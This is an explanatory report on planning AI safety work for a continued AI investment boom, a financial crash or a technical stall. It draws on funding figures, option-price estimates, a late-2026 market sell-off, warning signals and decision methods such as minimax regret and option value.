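# Planning AI safety work for both a continued AI boom and a crash

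## What a boom or a crash would change for AI safety work

AI safety work aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including harm from which no society could recover. Technical researchers study how to make AI models behave as their developers intend, how to interpret what happens inside them, and how to contain a model that misbehaves. Testers outside the AI companies, such as the American non-profit METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, measure what new models can do and whether their safeguards hold. Policy specialists draft laws and advise governments. Campaigners try to win public support for such laws, or for halting AI development altogether. The field is small. By a rough count, about 1,100 people worked in it full time in 2025, though that probably misses many academics.

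Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among them), employ some of the people who work on AI safety, and governments employ others. Philanthropy pays for most of the rest. The biggest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to technical safety, security and the training of newcomers rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and should pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, against roughly $570 million in 2025 for those with a figure for that year. Some money is counted twice because funders give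 through one another, but Coefficient still accounts for more than half. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is next with an expected $250 million. Companies and governments also provide some support. For example, the chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years.

Safety organisations are using this money to expand. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity with help from a three-year, $68 million grant, and the research lab Redwood Research has more than $70 million for two years. Whether they can keep growing depends partly on how well the AI industry does. According to a forecast in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, nine American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion on capital projects in 2026, twice as much as the year before,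 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. But investors have become less confident. Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that Nvidia's share price fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November 2026.

### Money and technology

Talk of an "AI bubble" often confuses whether money will keep flowing into AI with whether the technology will keep improving, so this section uses separate terms. A boom is continued rapid growth of investment in AI companies, chips and data centres. A financial crash is a large, lasting fall in AI share prices and in the money available to AI companies. A technical stall is a marked slowdown in the improvement of new models. Under these definitions, a crash and a stall can each happen without the other.

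The forum post *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* (2025) asked whether a crash would lead readers to think artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system able to do any intellectual work a person can) is much further off. The answer depends on why prices fell. Anton Leicht points out in *Bubble Politics* that nobody can invest in "AI being a big deal". Investors can buy chipmakers, data centres, or companies that build products on other firms' models, and some of these bets can succeed only if others fail. If a few countries end up hosting computing for the whole world, the national data centres that other governments are paying for will lose money, and vice versa. Some investments therefore have to fail even if AI advances quickly, and nervous investors may sell the rest too.

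Crossing the two questions gives four scenarios.

| | Models keep improving | Models stall |
|---|---|---|
| **Money keeps flowing** | *Continued boom.* Revenue from AI grows fast enough that investors go on paying for larger data centres. | *Boom during a stall.* Delays in building data centres hold models back while investors keep spending in the hope of better ones. |
| **Money dries up** | *Financial crash with continued technical progress.* Revenue grows, but more slowly than share prices assumed, or a recession makes investors cautious. | *Financial crash with a technical stall.* New models disappoint, investors pull out, and the labs cut the research that might have produced better models. |

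Three of these scenarios can last long enough to plan around: a continued boom, a financial crash in which technical progress continues, and a financial crash in which it stalls.

AI progress could stall while the boom continues. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger data centres take longer to build, which slows growth in computing power ("compute") and therefore AI progress. But investors are paying for each larger system because they expect it to do more than the last. A contributor to the discussion *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains* calculated that on the current trend each AI company would need a single 5-gigawatt training system in 2028, about the output of five large nuclear reactors, and judged that sustaining such spending would take significant gains in capability. Customers who are still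 learning to use existing models might keep revenue rising for a year or two, hiding the stall. After that, investment would probably fall, and the fall would be harder than an earlier one because more of the money would by then be borrowed.

### A short history of the debate

In May 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned that a fall in AI shares could shrink safety donors' wealth and make people who had raised concerns about AI look foolish. The same year, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, asked what others would do in an industry-wide crash and proposed passing safety laws while companies were lobbying less. In April 2025 Remmelt argued in *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* that a crash would weaken the labs but find the safety community unprepared, and wanted to fund a separate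 movement outside that community. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, which some policymakers saw as a flop, Leicht argued that AI progress would survive a crash but the policy conversation might not. In December 2025 Yarrow Bouchard, in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, hoped that a crash would push effective altruists to re-examine their belief that AGI is close.

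People outside these circles have since taken up the subject. In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, whose report *After the AI Crash* treats a crash as a chance to reform the technology sector.

Todd, Remmelt, Leicht and Bouchard all raise the possibility that a crash would damage the standing of people who warn about powerful AI. Remmelt and Leicht expect this, Todd thought it could happen, and Bouchard thinks it is too early to tell. They also disagree about what, if anything, would make up for the damage.

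### How a crash would reach safety work

A boom or a crash would affect AI safety work most directly through donors' wealth, since many donors hold AI shares. Coefficient Giving staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into the field within several years. Much of the money lost in a crash would therefore be money that safety organisations had not yet received. A group with a three-year grant in the bank could keep paying salaries, but one that had hired in expectation of new donations could not. Todd expected funding to tighten less than it did in 2023, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX removed a major donor, and Bouchard is confident that funding will not disappear. Neither offers a calculation, and Todd was writing before the sums at stake grew to their present size.

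Public attention would also shift, but the direction is unclear. Todd thought the issue would lose some of its urgency and new laws would become harder to pass for some years. Remmelt expects outrage over wasted money and reckless harm. Both could be right, because the public can pay more attention to AI companies and less to the dangers of powerful AI. People who have lost savings have an obvious reason to demand rules on accounting and debt, but no special reason to demand tests for whether a model can help make a weapon.

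A crash could also damage the credibility of AI safety advocates. According to Leicht, a fall in share prices would seem to refute those who had spent years telling officials that AI would advance faster than expected. Todd did not think this reaction would be rational, since a halving of AI shares would barely change his own view of how much effort AI safety deserves. He also worried that cancelled projects would hurt morale, that low morale would lead to quarrels within the field, and that these quarrels would attract hostile coverage. The damage would last longer if AI progress stalled than if models kept improving, since each new release would help repair the advocates' reputations.

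Optimists hope a crash would weaken the AI companies' bargaining power. Remmelt expects executives short of money and attention to struggle against coordinated efforts to restrict them. Leicht notes that the companies rely on governments for permits, energy, favourable readings of copyright law and large orders, and that politicians could withdraw this support once it became embarrassing. This supports Remmelt's view, although Leicht draws a gloomier conclusion from it. Several readers replied to Remmelt that the strongest companies would survive. Google has other income, Microsoft or Amazon could rescue or absorb a failing partner, and a company that hires its rivals' researchers might emerge with more influence than before. So a crash would weaken the industry unevenly, and the labs that depend most on outside investors would lose the most. People also disagree about whether legislators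 would use the opportunity to pass safety rules.

### How much a crash would slow AI development

A crash could also slow AI development, giving researchers and legislators more time, which could offset some of the losses elsewhere. Todd estimated that a 50% fall in AI share prices might add a couple of years to his timeline for AI to transform the world. Leicht expected a smaller effect. He wrote that the companies' valuations would suffer and they would have somewhat less compute, but that funding for the next few years of construction was already "mostly committed".

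The two positions are closer than they sound. Todd later added that past investment had already "baked in" much of the growth in compute, so a cut in spending might take a couple of years to slow that growth, and by then new advances might have drawn investors back. But investment commitments may not be firm. One of Remmelt's readers noted that venture investors usually pay in instalments and often keep the right to stop. Chips already installed will run whatever the stock market does, but forecasts of next year's spending are not binding.

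Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to put numbers on this. They measure progress by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with a given reliability. At 50% reliability it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and the algorithms improve as labs spend compute on experiments. Write A for algorithmic efficiency and E for experimental compute:

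dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. A eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The growth rates of both ingredients of progress are then proportional to that of compute, and so is the growth rate of time horizon. If the growth rate of compute halves, time horizon doubles every fourteen months instead of every seven.

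To check their theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms and differ only in compute. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, with some levelling off at the top. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive. They then applied the theory to OpenAI's own spending projections, which include no crash but have compute growing on trend until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those projections, AI can do tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than if compute had stayed on trend.

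The same rule gives a rough estimate of how long a crash would delay progress. Suppose construction already under way keeps compute growing on trend for two years, and growth then halves for four. Those four years would yield two years' worth of progress, so after six years models would be where the old trend would have put them after four. That is a two-year delay, which happens to match Todd's guess. If growth stopped entirely for the same four years, the delay would be close to four years.

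Several things could make it shorter. The model assumes that compute, not research labour, limits progress, which rules out AI speeding up its own development. That assumption looks weaker now that more AI agents can write code, a trend Coefficient Giving cites among its reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner. A crash would also make compute cheap. Another of Remmelt's readers observed that labs can cut research spending at short notice. Data centres built to serve customers, however, need years of use to pay for themselves, so a slump would leave their owners with capacity to sell at low prices. This worries Remmelt because researchers freed from the pressure to ship products could spend the chips' remaining three years or so looking for more efficient designs. A crash in American shares also need not slow everyone. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance*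 (2025) argues that China could benefit in the long term.

The timing of a slowdown in AI matters as much as the length of the delay it causes. Share prices can halve in weeks, and donors and politicians can change their minds within months, but the slowdown might not begin for two years. If models kept improving through the crash, safety organisations would have less money and influence during that period, without gaining any extra time to do their work.

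## Judging how likely a crash is and which kind is under way

Anyone planning around a crash has to judge how likely one is and, once prices start to fall, whether AI progress has slowed or only funding has. Option prices give a rough estimate of the likelihood, but they help very little in distinguishing the two kinds of crash. That requires evidence about the AI models themselves.

### What option prices imply

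A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price on a fixed date. It works as insurance against a fall, so it costs more when traders think a deep fall is likelier. The standard pricing model, Black–Scholes, converts that cost into a probability that the share will end below a chosen price K:

P(share ends below K) = N(−d₂), with d₂ = [ln(S/K) + (r − s²/2)T] / (s√T)

S is today's share price, T is the number of years until the fixed date, r is the yearly interest rate on a safe loan, written as a fraction, and ln is the natural logarithm. The implied volatility, s, is the size of the share's yearly swings that would make the model match the prices traders pay for options. N(x) is the chance that a random draw from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is below x. The term d₂ measures how many standard deviations K lies below the middle of the range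 of outcomes.

For a halving within a year, S/K is 2 and ln 2 is 0.693. With 60% volatility and an interest rate of 5%, d₂ is (0.693 + 0.05 − 0.18) / 0.6, or 0.94, and the probability is about 17%. With 50% volatility, d₂ rises to 1.24 and the probability drops to about 11%.

In May 2024 Todd put Nvidia's implied volatility at about 60%. He put the chance that the share price would fall by more than half within a year at about 15%, a little less than the formula gives. Some of his readers got much lower figures from the same market. One looked up the option's delta, the amount its price moves when the share moves by a dollar, and found about 5% for a fall below $450, roughly half the share price at the time. Another called delta the best stand-in for the probability.

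Delta is a poor stand-in for the probability of a payout here. A put's delta, ignoring its minus sign, is N(−d₁), where d₁ = d₂ + s√T, and the extra term s√T is large for a volatile share over a whole year. A reader with a Bloomberg terminal reported volatilities of 51% to 54% for these options. At those values the formula gives a probability of 11% to 13% and a delta of 4% to 5%, so most of the disagreement disappears. Another reader was puzzled by the put's $13 price, because a 5% chance of paying out would imply an average payout of $260 when it did, more than half the maximum. At a 12% chance, that average is about $110, which is unremarkable.

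Even the corrected figure is probably higher than investors' own forecast. People pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, and the price of a put includes that extra amount. The formula also assumes that the share will earn only the safe interest rate on average, but people who hold risky shares normally expect more. If they expect 15% a year, replacing r with 0.15 lowers the 17% to about 13%.

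The formula also covers only the price on the closing date. Under the same assumptions, the chance that the share will have halved *at some point* during the year is about 31%, nearly double the chance that it ends the year at or below half its starting price. The ending price usually matters more to a safety organisation because donors can wait out a brief fall, unless they have to sell before the price recovers.

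One of Todd's readers asked whether option traders already knew that new technologies tend to produce booms and busts. Todd said they probably did, but he thought markets were least efficient in big swings that affect a whole class of assets. That is a reason to treat the option figure as a starting point and adjust it a little. He also noted that Nvidia's shares had fallen 60% in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year, so the fall came just before the biggest surge of interest in AI so far.

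### A bet on a crash

Remmelt offered a public bet of $25,000, at odds of 1 to 7, that an AI market crash would come within about a year. At those odds he would break even if the chance of a crash were one in eight, or 12.5%. He had guessed elsewhere that the chance was 40%, which would have given him an expected profit of $2.20 for every dollar he staked. A reader pointed out this wide margin. The odds therefore show only that Remmelt thought the chance of a crash was above 12.5%, and little about how far above.

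Remmelt wanted the bet to measure money going into AI companies rather than share prices, which can fall without any real cut in spending on AI. He would look for investors making smaller offers or withdrawing them, and for customers cancelling subscriptions. He planned to give any winnings to people organising to restrict AI companies. A reader objected that a general recession would win him the bet under these terms, and suggested cancelling it if the whole market fell together. Remmelt replied that he cared about AI companies growing weaker, whatever the cause, though he accepted that a general crash would also make organisers harder to fund. The reader did not take the bet, because they did not have $25,000 to spare and thought a fall in AI spending quite likely themselves.

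The crash did not happen by Remmelt's measure. Investment in AI kept growing, and the big cloud companies were on course to double their capital spending in 2026. One lost bet is weak evidence against his 40% estimate, since an event with a 40% chance will probably not happen.

### How AI investments can fail while AI succeeds

Prices can fall for reasons that have little to do with models' capabilities. Leicht's point that some AI bets can pay off only if others fail applies to the frontier labs too. Investors have backed both the labs and the "wrapper" companies that build products on the labs' models. The wrappers fail if general models absorb the features of those products, but otherwise the labs may never earn the profits needed to justify their valuations. Once it becomes clear which outcome is happening, investors who bet on the other one sell.

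The companies also rely on government support, so a change in political mood can directly affect share prices. Finally, many people who own AI shares have no strong belief in the technology. They can see that AI makes up a growing part of the stock market and economic growth, as fashionable industries did in past bubbles, and they may sell at the first bad news.

Leicht thinks investors also misread technical news, overreacting to R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and underreacting to OpenAI's o-series, which showed that models improve when they spend more computing time on each answer. If he is right, a fall in share prices on the day a model comes out is weak evidence about the model.

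### The sell-off of late 2026

Politics and nervous investors both contributed to the sell-off that began in autumn 2026. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, reached its record high on 6 October. In the midterm elections in early November, candidates who wanted to slow the building of data centres won federal and state offices. Shares rose the day after the vote, then fell sharply on 5 November. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the S&P 500 closed down 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes more technology companies, closed down 5.5%. Shares in the chipmaker AMD fell 17.3% that day.

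In this hypothetical scenario, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, then leaves over a personal scandal that raises questions about national security. The company reports strong results and raises its revenue forecast, but its shares keep falling.

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November, in the middle of all this. According to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), it raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest listing in history, and the shares opened at $111.50. They closed at $97.17, as IANS reported in *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026). The next day they closed at $88.91, Bomey reported. An investor measuring from the first day's close would call that a fall of 8.5%. Measured from the highest price during the first day, $115.10, it was 23%. (For donors who hold Anthropic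 shares, the listing also brought closer the day when they can sell.)

That Friday, 20 November, was the low point. The S&P 500 closed down 3.7%, its seventh daily fall in a row. The Nasdaq Composite closed down 5.3%, wiping out its gains for the year. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, named worries about heavy spending, the election results and Nvidia's leadership among the causes. Reuters had also reported that American regulators were investigating Nvidia's accounting. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported in *美股收盘* (2026) that the Nasdaq-100, which tracks the largest companies on the Nasdaq exchange, closed 20% below its high, the usual definition of a bear market.

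On Monday 23 November, Nvidia's board brought Huang back and the company's shares rose 31.5%. They were still about 31% below their level of 6 October, because the rise was measured from a lower price. The S&P 500 recovered just over half of the previous week's loss, according to AP's *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026). Shares drifted upwards for another week.

US stocks fell again on 4 December after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current monthly revenue times twelve) was about $50 billion. That was nearly 20% below the company's target and roughly unchanged from two months earlier. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) also mentions a muted response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Nvidia closed down 7.8% after a separate report that it would miss the deadline for filing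 its quarterly accounts.

All the figures below are closing prices. The distances from the October highs follow from the published levels.

| Close | S&P 500 (day's change) | Below October high | Nasdaq Composite (day's change) | Below October high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | 7,354 (−4.4%) | 6% | 24,315 (−5.5%) | 12% |
| 20 November | 6,910 (−3.7%) | 12% | 22,618 (−5.3%) | 18% |
| 23 November | 7,237 (+4.7%) | 7% | 24,090 (+6.5%) | 13% |
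| 30 November | 7,345 (+0.6%) | 6% | 24,479 (+1.4%) | 11% |
| 4 December | 7,297 (−1.5%) | 7% | 24,187 (−2.4%) | 12% |

Both indexes ended the period within 1% of their 5 November closing levels. Someone who checked prices only on those two days would have missed very little of importance by not seeing the panic and recovery in between.

### Signals about the money

The table covers only two months of share prices, and a fall in prices is a financial crash only if it lasts and the companies also run short of money. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) recommends watching companies' spending plans, free cash flow and credit spreads to see whether the money is running out.

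Free cash flow is what a company has left from its operations after paying for buildings and equipment. When it is negative, the company must borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building. The European Central Bank (ECB) found in November that free cash flow had turned negative during 2026 for most of the "hyperscalers", the giant American cloud companies. The bank cites forecasts that the largest American technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion on capital projects by 2030. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reported that the ECB counted more than $4 trillion in obligations that do not appear on company balance sheets.

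The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) judged that AI share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". It also warned that AI companies invest in and buy from one another, which makes it hard to tell how much outside demand there is. Croucher notes, though, that the ECB reported hyperscalers' profits broadly keeping up with expectations so far. The bank also thinks a debt-funded boom could end in losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy, which would be a financial crash without a technical stall.

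A credit spread is the extra interest a company pays compared with a government borrowing for the same period. The American government was paying about 5% on ten-year loans in early December, which made borrowing more expensive for everyone. If the spread on AI companies' debt also widens, lenders are doubting those companies in particular. The spread can widen before any company cuts its spending, so it is one of the earlier warnings available.

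Funding had become more expensive by December, but it was still available. Anthropic raised its $81.3 billion in one of the worst weeks for technology shares since 2020. On 23 November the cloud company Oracle announced that it had all the funding it needed to supply OpenAI with computing power. Oracle's shares rose 12% that day, but by 4 December they had fallen to their lowest level in more than three years. Analysts at Barclays expected the industry's troubles to make construction slower and more selective, but not to stop it.

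OpenAI's revenue is harder to interpret. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold yearly rate, with Anthropic growing much faster than OpenAI. Two flat months at OpenAI could therefore mean that customers moved to a rival, that they had enough AI for now, or that GPT-6.2 was not much better than its predecessor. Only the last of these would suggest a technical stall. The labs' combined revenue growth would be a better signal than any one lab's.

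### Signals about the technology

The strongest recent evidence on technical progress suggests that it is speeding up. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October with access to company data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

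Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's help with the research caused about 80% of the speed-up. It also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

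This result has two limits as evidence for judging a crash. The speed-up was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, so progress across the industry may have sped up less than progress at Anthropic. METR also suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

The other limit is that labs used chips and money secured before the sell-off to build the models METR studied. The models' quality shows that the technology was not stalling when prices began to fall, but not whether progress would continue through a long shortage of money.

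Progress is also becoming harder to measure, as METR staff note in a report on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). When models score close to the maximum on a test, a stall and a breakthrough can produce the same result.

The table sets the signals side by side.

| Signal | Crash while models keep improving | Crash with a technical stall | Early December 2026 |
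|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Fall | Fall | Nasdaq Composite 12% below its high |
| Borrowing and cash | Lenders pull back | Lenders pull back | Cash flow negative at most hyperscalers, but large sums still available |
| Revenue of all labs | Grows more slowly than investors hoped | Flattens, perhaps after a delay | OpenAI flat for two months |
| New models | Clearly better than the last | Little better than the last | Progress about twice as fast at Anthropic, 1.4 times across developers |

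The signals in the first two rows look the same in either kind of crash, so they only help to show whether one is coming. The last two rows help to show which kind it is. The signals of early December fit a sharp correction in an industry that was still raising money and improving its products. If the correction did turn into a crash, the evidence favoured the kind in which models keep improving. Nobody could yet tell whether lenders would go on funding negative cash flow at interest rates of 5% or more, or whether the cool reception of GPT-6.2 was a first sign of trouble with the technology.

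### Updating on new evidence

Odds make it easy to combine signals like these. As an illustration, suppose a planner thinks that a crash, if it comes, is three times as likely to be purely financial as to involve a technical stall. That gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75% against 25%. Then two leading labs release flagship models that barely improve on their predecessors. The planner judges that such a disappointment has a 40% chance in a stall and a 10% chance in a purely financial crash. Because it is four times as likely in a stall, the planner multiplies the stall's side of the odds by four, and 3 to 1 becomes 3 to 4.

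Of 100 crashes, 75 would be purely financial and 25 would involve a stall. The disappointing releases would occur in 7.5 of the financial crashes and 10 of the crashes with a stall. Seeing such releases therefore raises the probability of a stall from 25% to 57%, or 10 out of 17.5.

A further 5% fall in the Nasdaq would leave these odds almost unchanged, because such falls are about equally common in both kinds of crash. The planner should also avoid counting the same news twice. Ten articles about OpenAI's revenue that all rely on one Wall Street Journal report are one piece of evidence.

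### Choosing triggers in advance

A trigger is an observation, chosen beforehand, that sets off a planned action. Writing it down early matters because a lasting correction and a passing panic look alike while they are happening, as Croucher observes, and people who decide in the middle of a bad week are likely to be swayed by the mood.

A useful trigger specifies the measure, the level, how long it must last, who checks it and what they will do if it is met. For share prices, a monthly average of closing prices works better than any single day's price. On 20 November the VIX, an index of how turbulent traders expect the market to be, reached 40 during the day but closed below 36. A rule based on daily extremes would have been triggered by a level that lasted less than a day.

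A safety organisation might, for example, delay new hiring if the Nasdaq Composite averages 20% below its high for a month. It might switch to a smaller budget if, in addition, two large cloud companies cut their spending plans or a frontier lab fails to raise money it sought. The second condition follows Remmelt's advice to watch the flow of funds. Neither condition had been met by 4 December.

For a technical stall, the trigger could be nine months in which no frontier lab clearly improves on an agreed set of tests. Delays that labs choose should not count, because they aren't evidence that progress has become harder. At the end of November, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was holding back the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security (AP, *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks*, 2026).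 The organisation should also use outside measurements where it can, because a company's own reporting can lag behind what its models can do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

One error is to act on every dip. Christopher Larkin of the broker E*Trade, quoted by 财联社, counted 15 corrections (falls of at least 10%) in American shares since 1983, five of which became bear markets. An organisation that cut staff at every correction would have been wrong two times in three. Cuts made on 20 November would have come one trading day before the market's biggest rise since April 2025.

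But two false alarms in three can be acceptable if the action is cheap. Let C be the cost of acting when no crash follows, and B the benefit of acting when one does. Acting pays if the probability of a crash is higher than C / (B + C). Suppose that delaying a hire costs $50,000 in lost work if the market recovers and saves $250,000 if funding collapses. The break-even probability is one in six, so Larkin's one in three is enough to justify the delay. Closing a team might cost $400,000 if the market recovers and save $500,000 if funding collapses. The break-even probability is then 44%, so a correction alone would not justify the closure. Larkin's count is only a rough guide, because it covers the whole market and a bear market is not always an AI crash.

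Waiting for certainty is the opposite error. Investors usually agree that a bubble has burst only long afterwards, when donors have already revised their plans. A stall in AI progress could take even longer to confirm, since labs release major models months apart and chips they have already ordered may hide the slowdown for a year or two. Planners should therefore set financial triggers that respond to incomplete evidence, and begin with steps that are easy to reverse. They can wait to rebuild a research programme around a stall until a second lab has also released disappointing models.

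## Comparing safety measures across the scenarios

Before any trigger for changing course is met, an organisation has to choose what to work on without knowing which scenario is coming. One way to choose is to score how much good each available measure would do in each scenario, then compare the scores by expected value or by largest regret. These two rules sometimes lead to different choices.

### A worked example

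Suppose a safety organisation has four options for next year's budget. It could place researchers inside frontier labs, campaign for laws that make labs undergo audits and report incidents, draft a package of stricter laws and hold it until a crisis gives politicians a reason to pass it, or save the money. The scores (out of 10) and probabilities below are invented only to show how the method works.

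| Measure | Continued boom (70%) | Crash with progress (20%) | Crash with stall (10%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work inside labs | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6.3 | 6 |
| Audit and incident-reporting laws | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5.7 | 3 |
| Package held for a crisis | 1 | 9 | 4 | 2.9 | 7 |
| Cash reserve | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3.9 | 5 |

Expected value is the average score weighted by the probability of each scenario. For work inside labs it is 0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 1, or 6.3, the highest of the four measures. Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best choice for the scenario that occurs. In a crash with progress, the crisis package scores 9 and lab work only 3, so choosing lab work has a regret of 6. The minimax regret rule is to choose the measure whose largest regret is smallest. The audit and reporting laws meet this test because they never fall more than 3 points short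 of the best choice.

Choosing the laws over lab work lowers an organisation's average score by 0.6 points and halves its largest regret, but whether the average falls at all depends on how likely a boom is. In a boom, lab work scores 2 points more than the laws. In a crash, the laws score an average of 2⅔ points more than lab work, provided a crash with progress stays twice as likely as a crash with a stall. If p is the probability of a boom, the two measures have the same expected value when 2p = 2⅔(1 − p), so p is about 57%. Below that, the laws beat lab work under both rules. Below about 32%, the crisis package has the highest expected value of all the measures. The cash reserve never has the highest expected value at this ratio, but it would if a boom were unlikely and most crashes involved a stall.

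### Regret and robustness

The statistician L. J. Savage wrote about minimax regret in 1950. He saw it as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about the probabilities and who have at least one option whose worst loss is acceptably small. At the American research institute RAND, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes built a method for long-term policy on the same idea in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They define the regret of strategy j in future f as

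Regret(j, f) = [highest Performance(j′, f) of any strategy j′] − Performance(j, f)

In robust decision making, a strategy is robust if its regret stays small across a wide range of futures and for people who value outcomes differently. Analysts generate many plausible futures on a computer and test each strategy in all of them. They then search for futures in which a promising strategy fails, revise the strategy and test it again. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) presents this as a way to use computers to make better decisions instead of better predictions.

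Savage himself had listed faults in his rule, so the RAND researchers did not simply adopt it. The rule can fail to produce a clear ranking. In a group, it gives a view held by one member as much weight as a view held by all the others, and members can steer the result by misreporting their beliefs. A very unlikely disaster can also decide the outcome. The researchers therefore use regret mainly to find a plan's weaknesses, and leave people to judge which weaknesses they can accept. Sometimes they divide regret by the best score in the scenario, since losing 3 points matters more when the best option scores 6 than when it scores 9. The largest relative regret in the example is 50% for the laws and 83% for lab work, so the laws still rank first.

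A small organisation can do a rough version on paper. The most useful habit to borrow from RAND is to ask how much the probabilities would have to change to change the answer. In the example, the answer changes when the chance of a boom is 57%. A planner who is unsure whether that chance is 65% or 80% can still be fairly confident that it is above 57%, and so doesn't need a more precise estimate.

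Policy analysts have already applied this approach to AI. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, identifies twenty policy options that its researchers judged to perform well in all five of their scenarios, including market consolidation, an arms race and international cooperation. They warn that a government that bets heavily on one outcome will be unprepared for the others. Twenty options are still far too many for a small organisation, so it would also have to rank them.

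### The value of keeping a choice open

Another reason not to commit everything to one scenario is that planners will know more later. The economists Arrow and Fisher studied this problem for land that an owner could preserve or develop in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Fisher set out the model in its simplest form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997).

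The owner decides in each of two periods whether to develop the land. Development is permanent, and the owner learns what it will be worth only at the start of the second period. Write B₀ for the later benefit of leaving the land alone, B₁ for the later benefit of developing it, and E for an average over everything that might happen. An owner who waits can choose after learning the facts, and expects E[max(B₀, B₁)]. An owner who has to settle the matter now, on averages alone, expects max(E[B₀], E[B₁]). The difference between them is the option value:

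Option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

The value of learning the facts before deciding can never be negative, because someone who knows them can always do at least as well as someone who has to guess. Fisher proved that it equals the value of postponing an investment, as defined in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of business investment. One literature had called it the value of information and the other the value of flexibility, but here neither information nor flexibility has any value without the other.

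In the example, an organisation that could wait until it knew the scenario would choose lab work in a boom, the crisis package in a crash with progress, and the reserve in a crash with a stall. Its expected score would be 0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 6, or 8.0. The best it can do without waiting is 6.3. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.7 points, and only if the scenario becomes clear in time and all four measures remain available. If a year of lost work costs more than that, the organisation should commit now. (A planner who gave the cash reserve a high score because it keeps choices open should not add the option value again.)

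According to the OECD, delay has this kind of value when the outcome is uncertain, the decision cannot be reversed, and there is a chance to learn more by waiting. There is little to gain by putting off hiring someone on a one-year contract, which is easy to reverse, but delay can be worthwhile before building a laboratory that has only one use.

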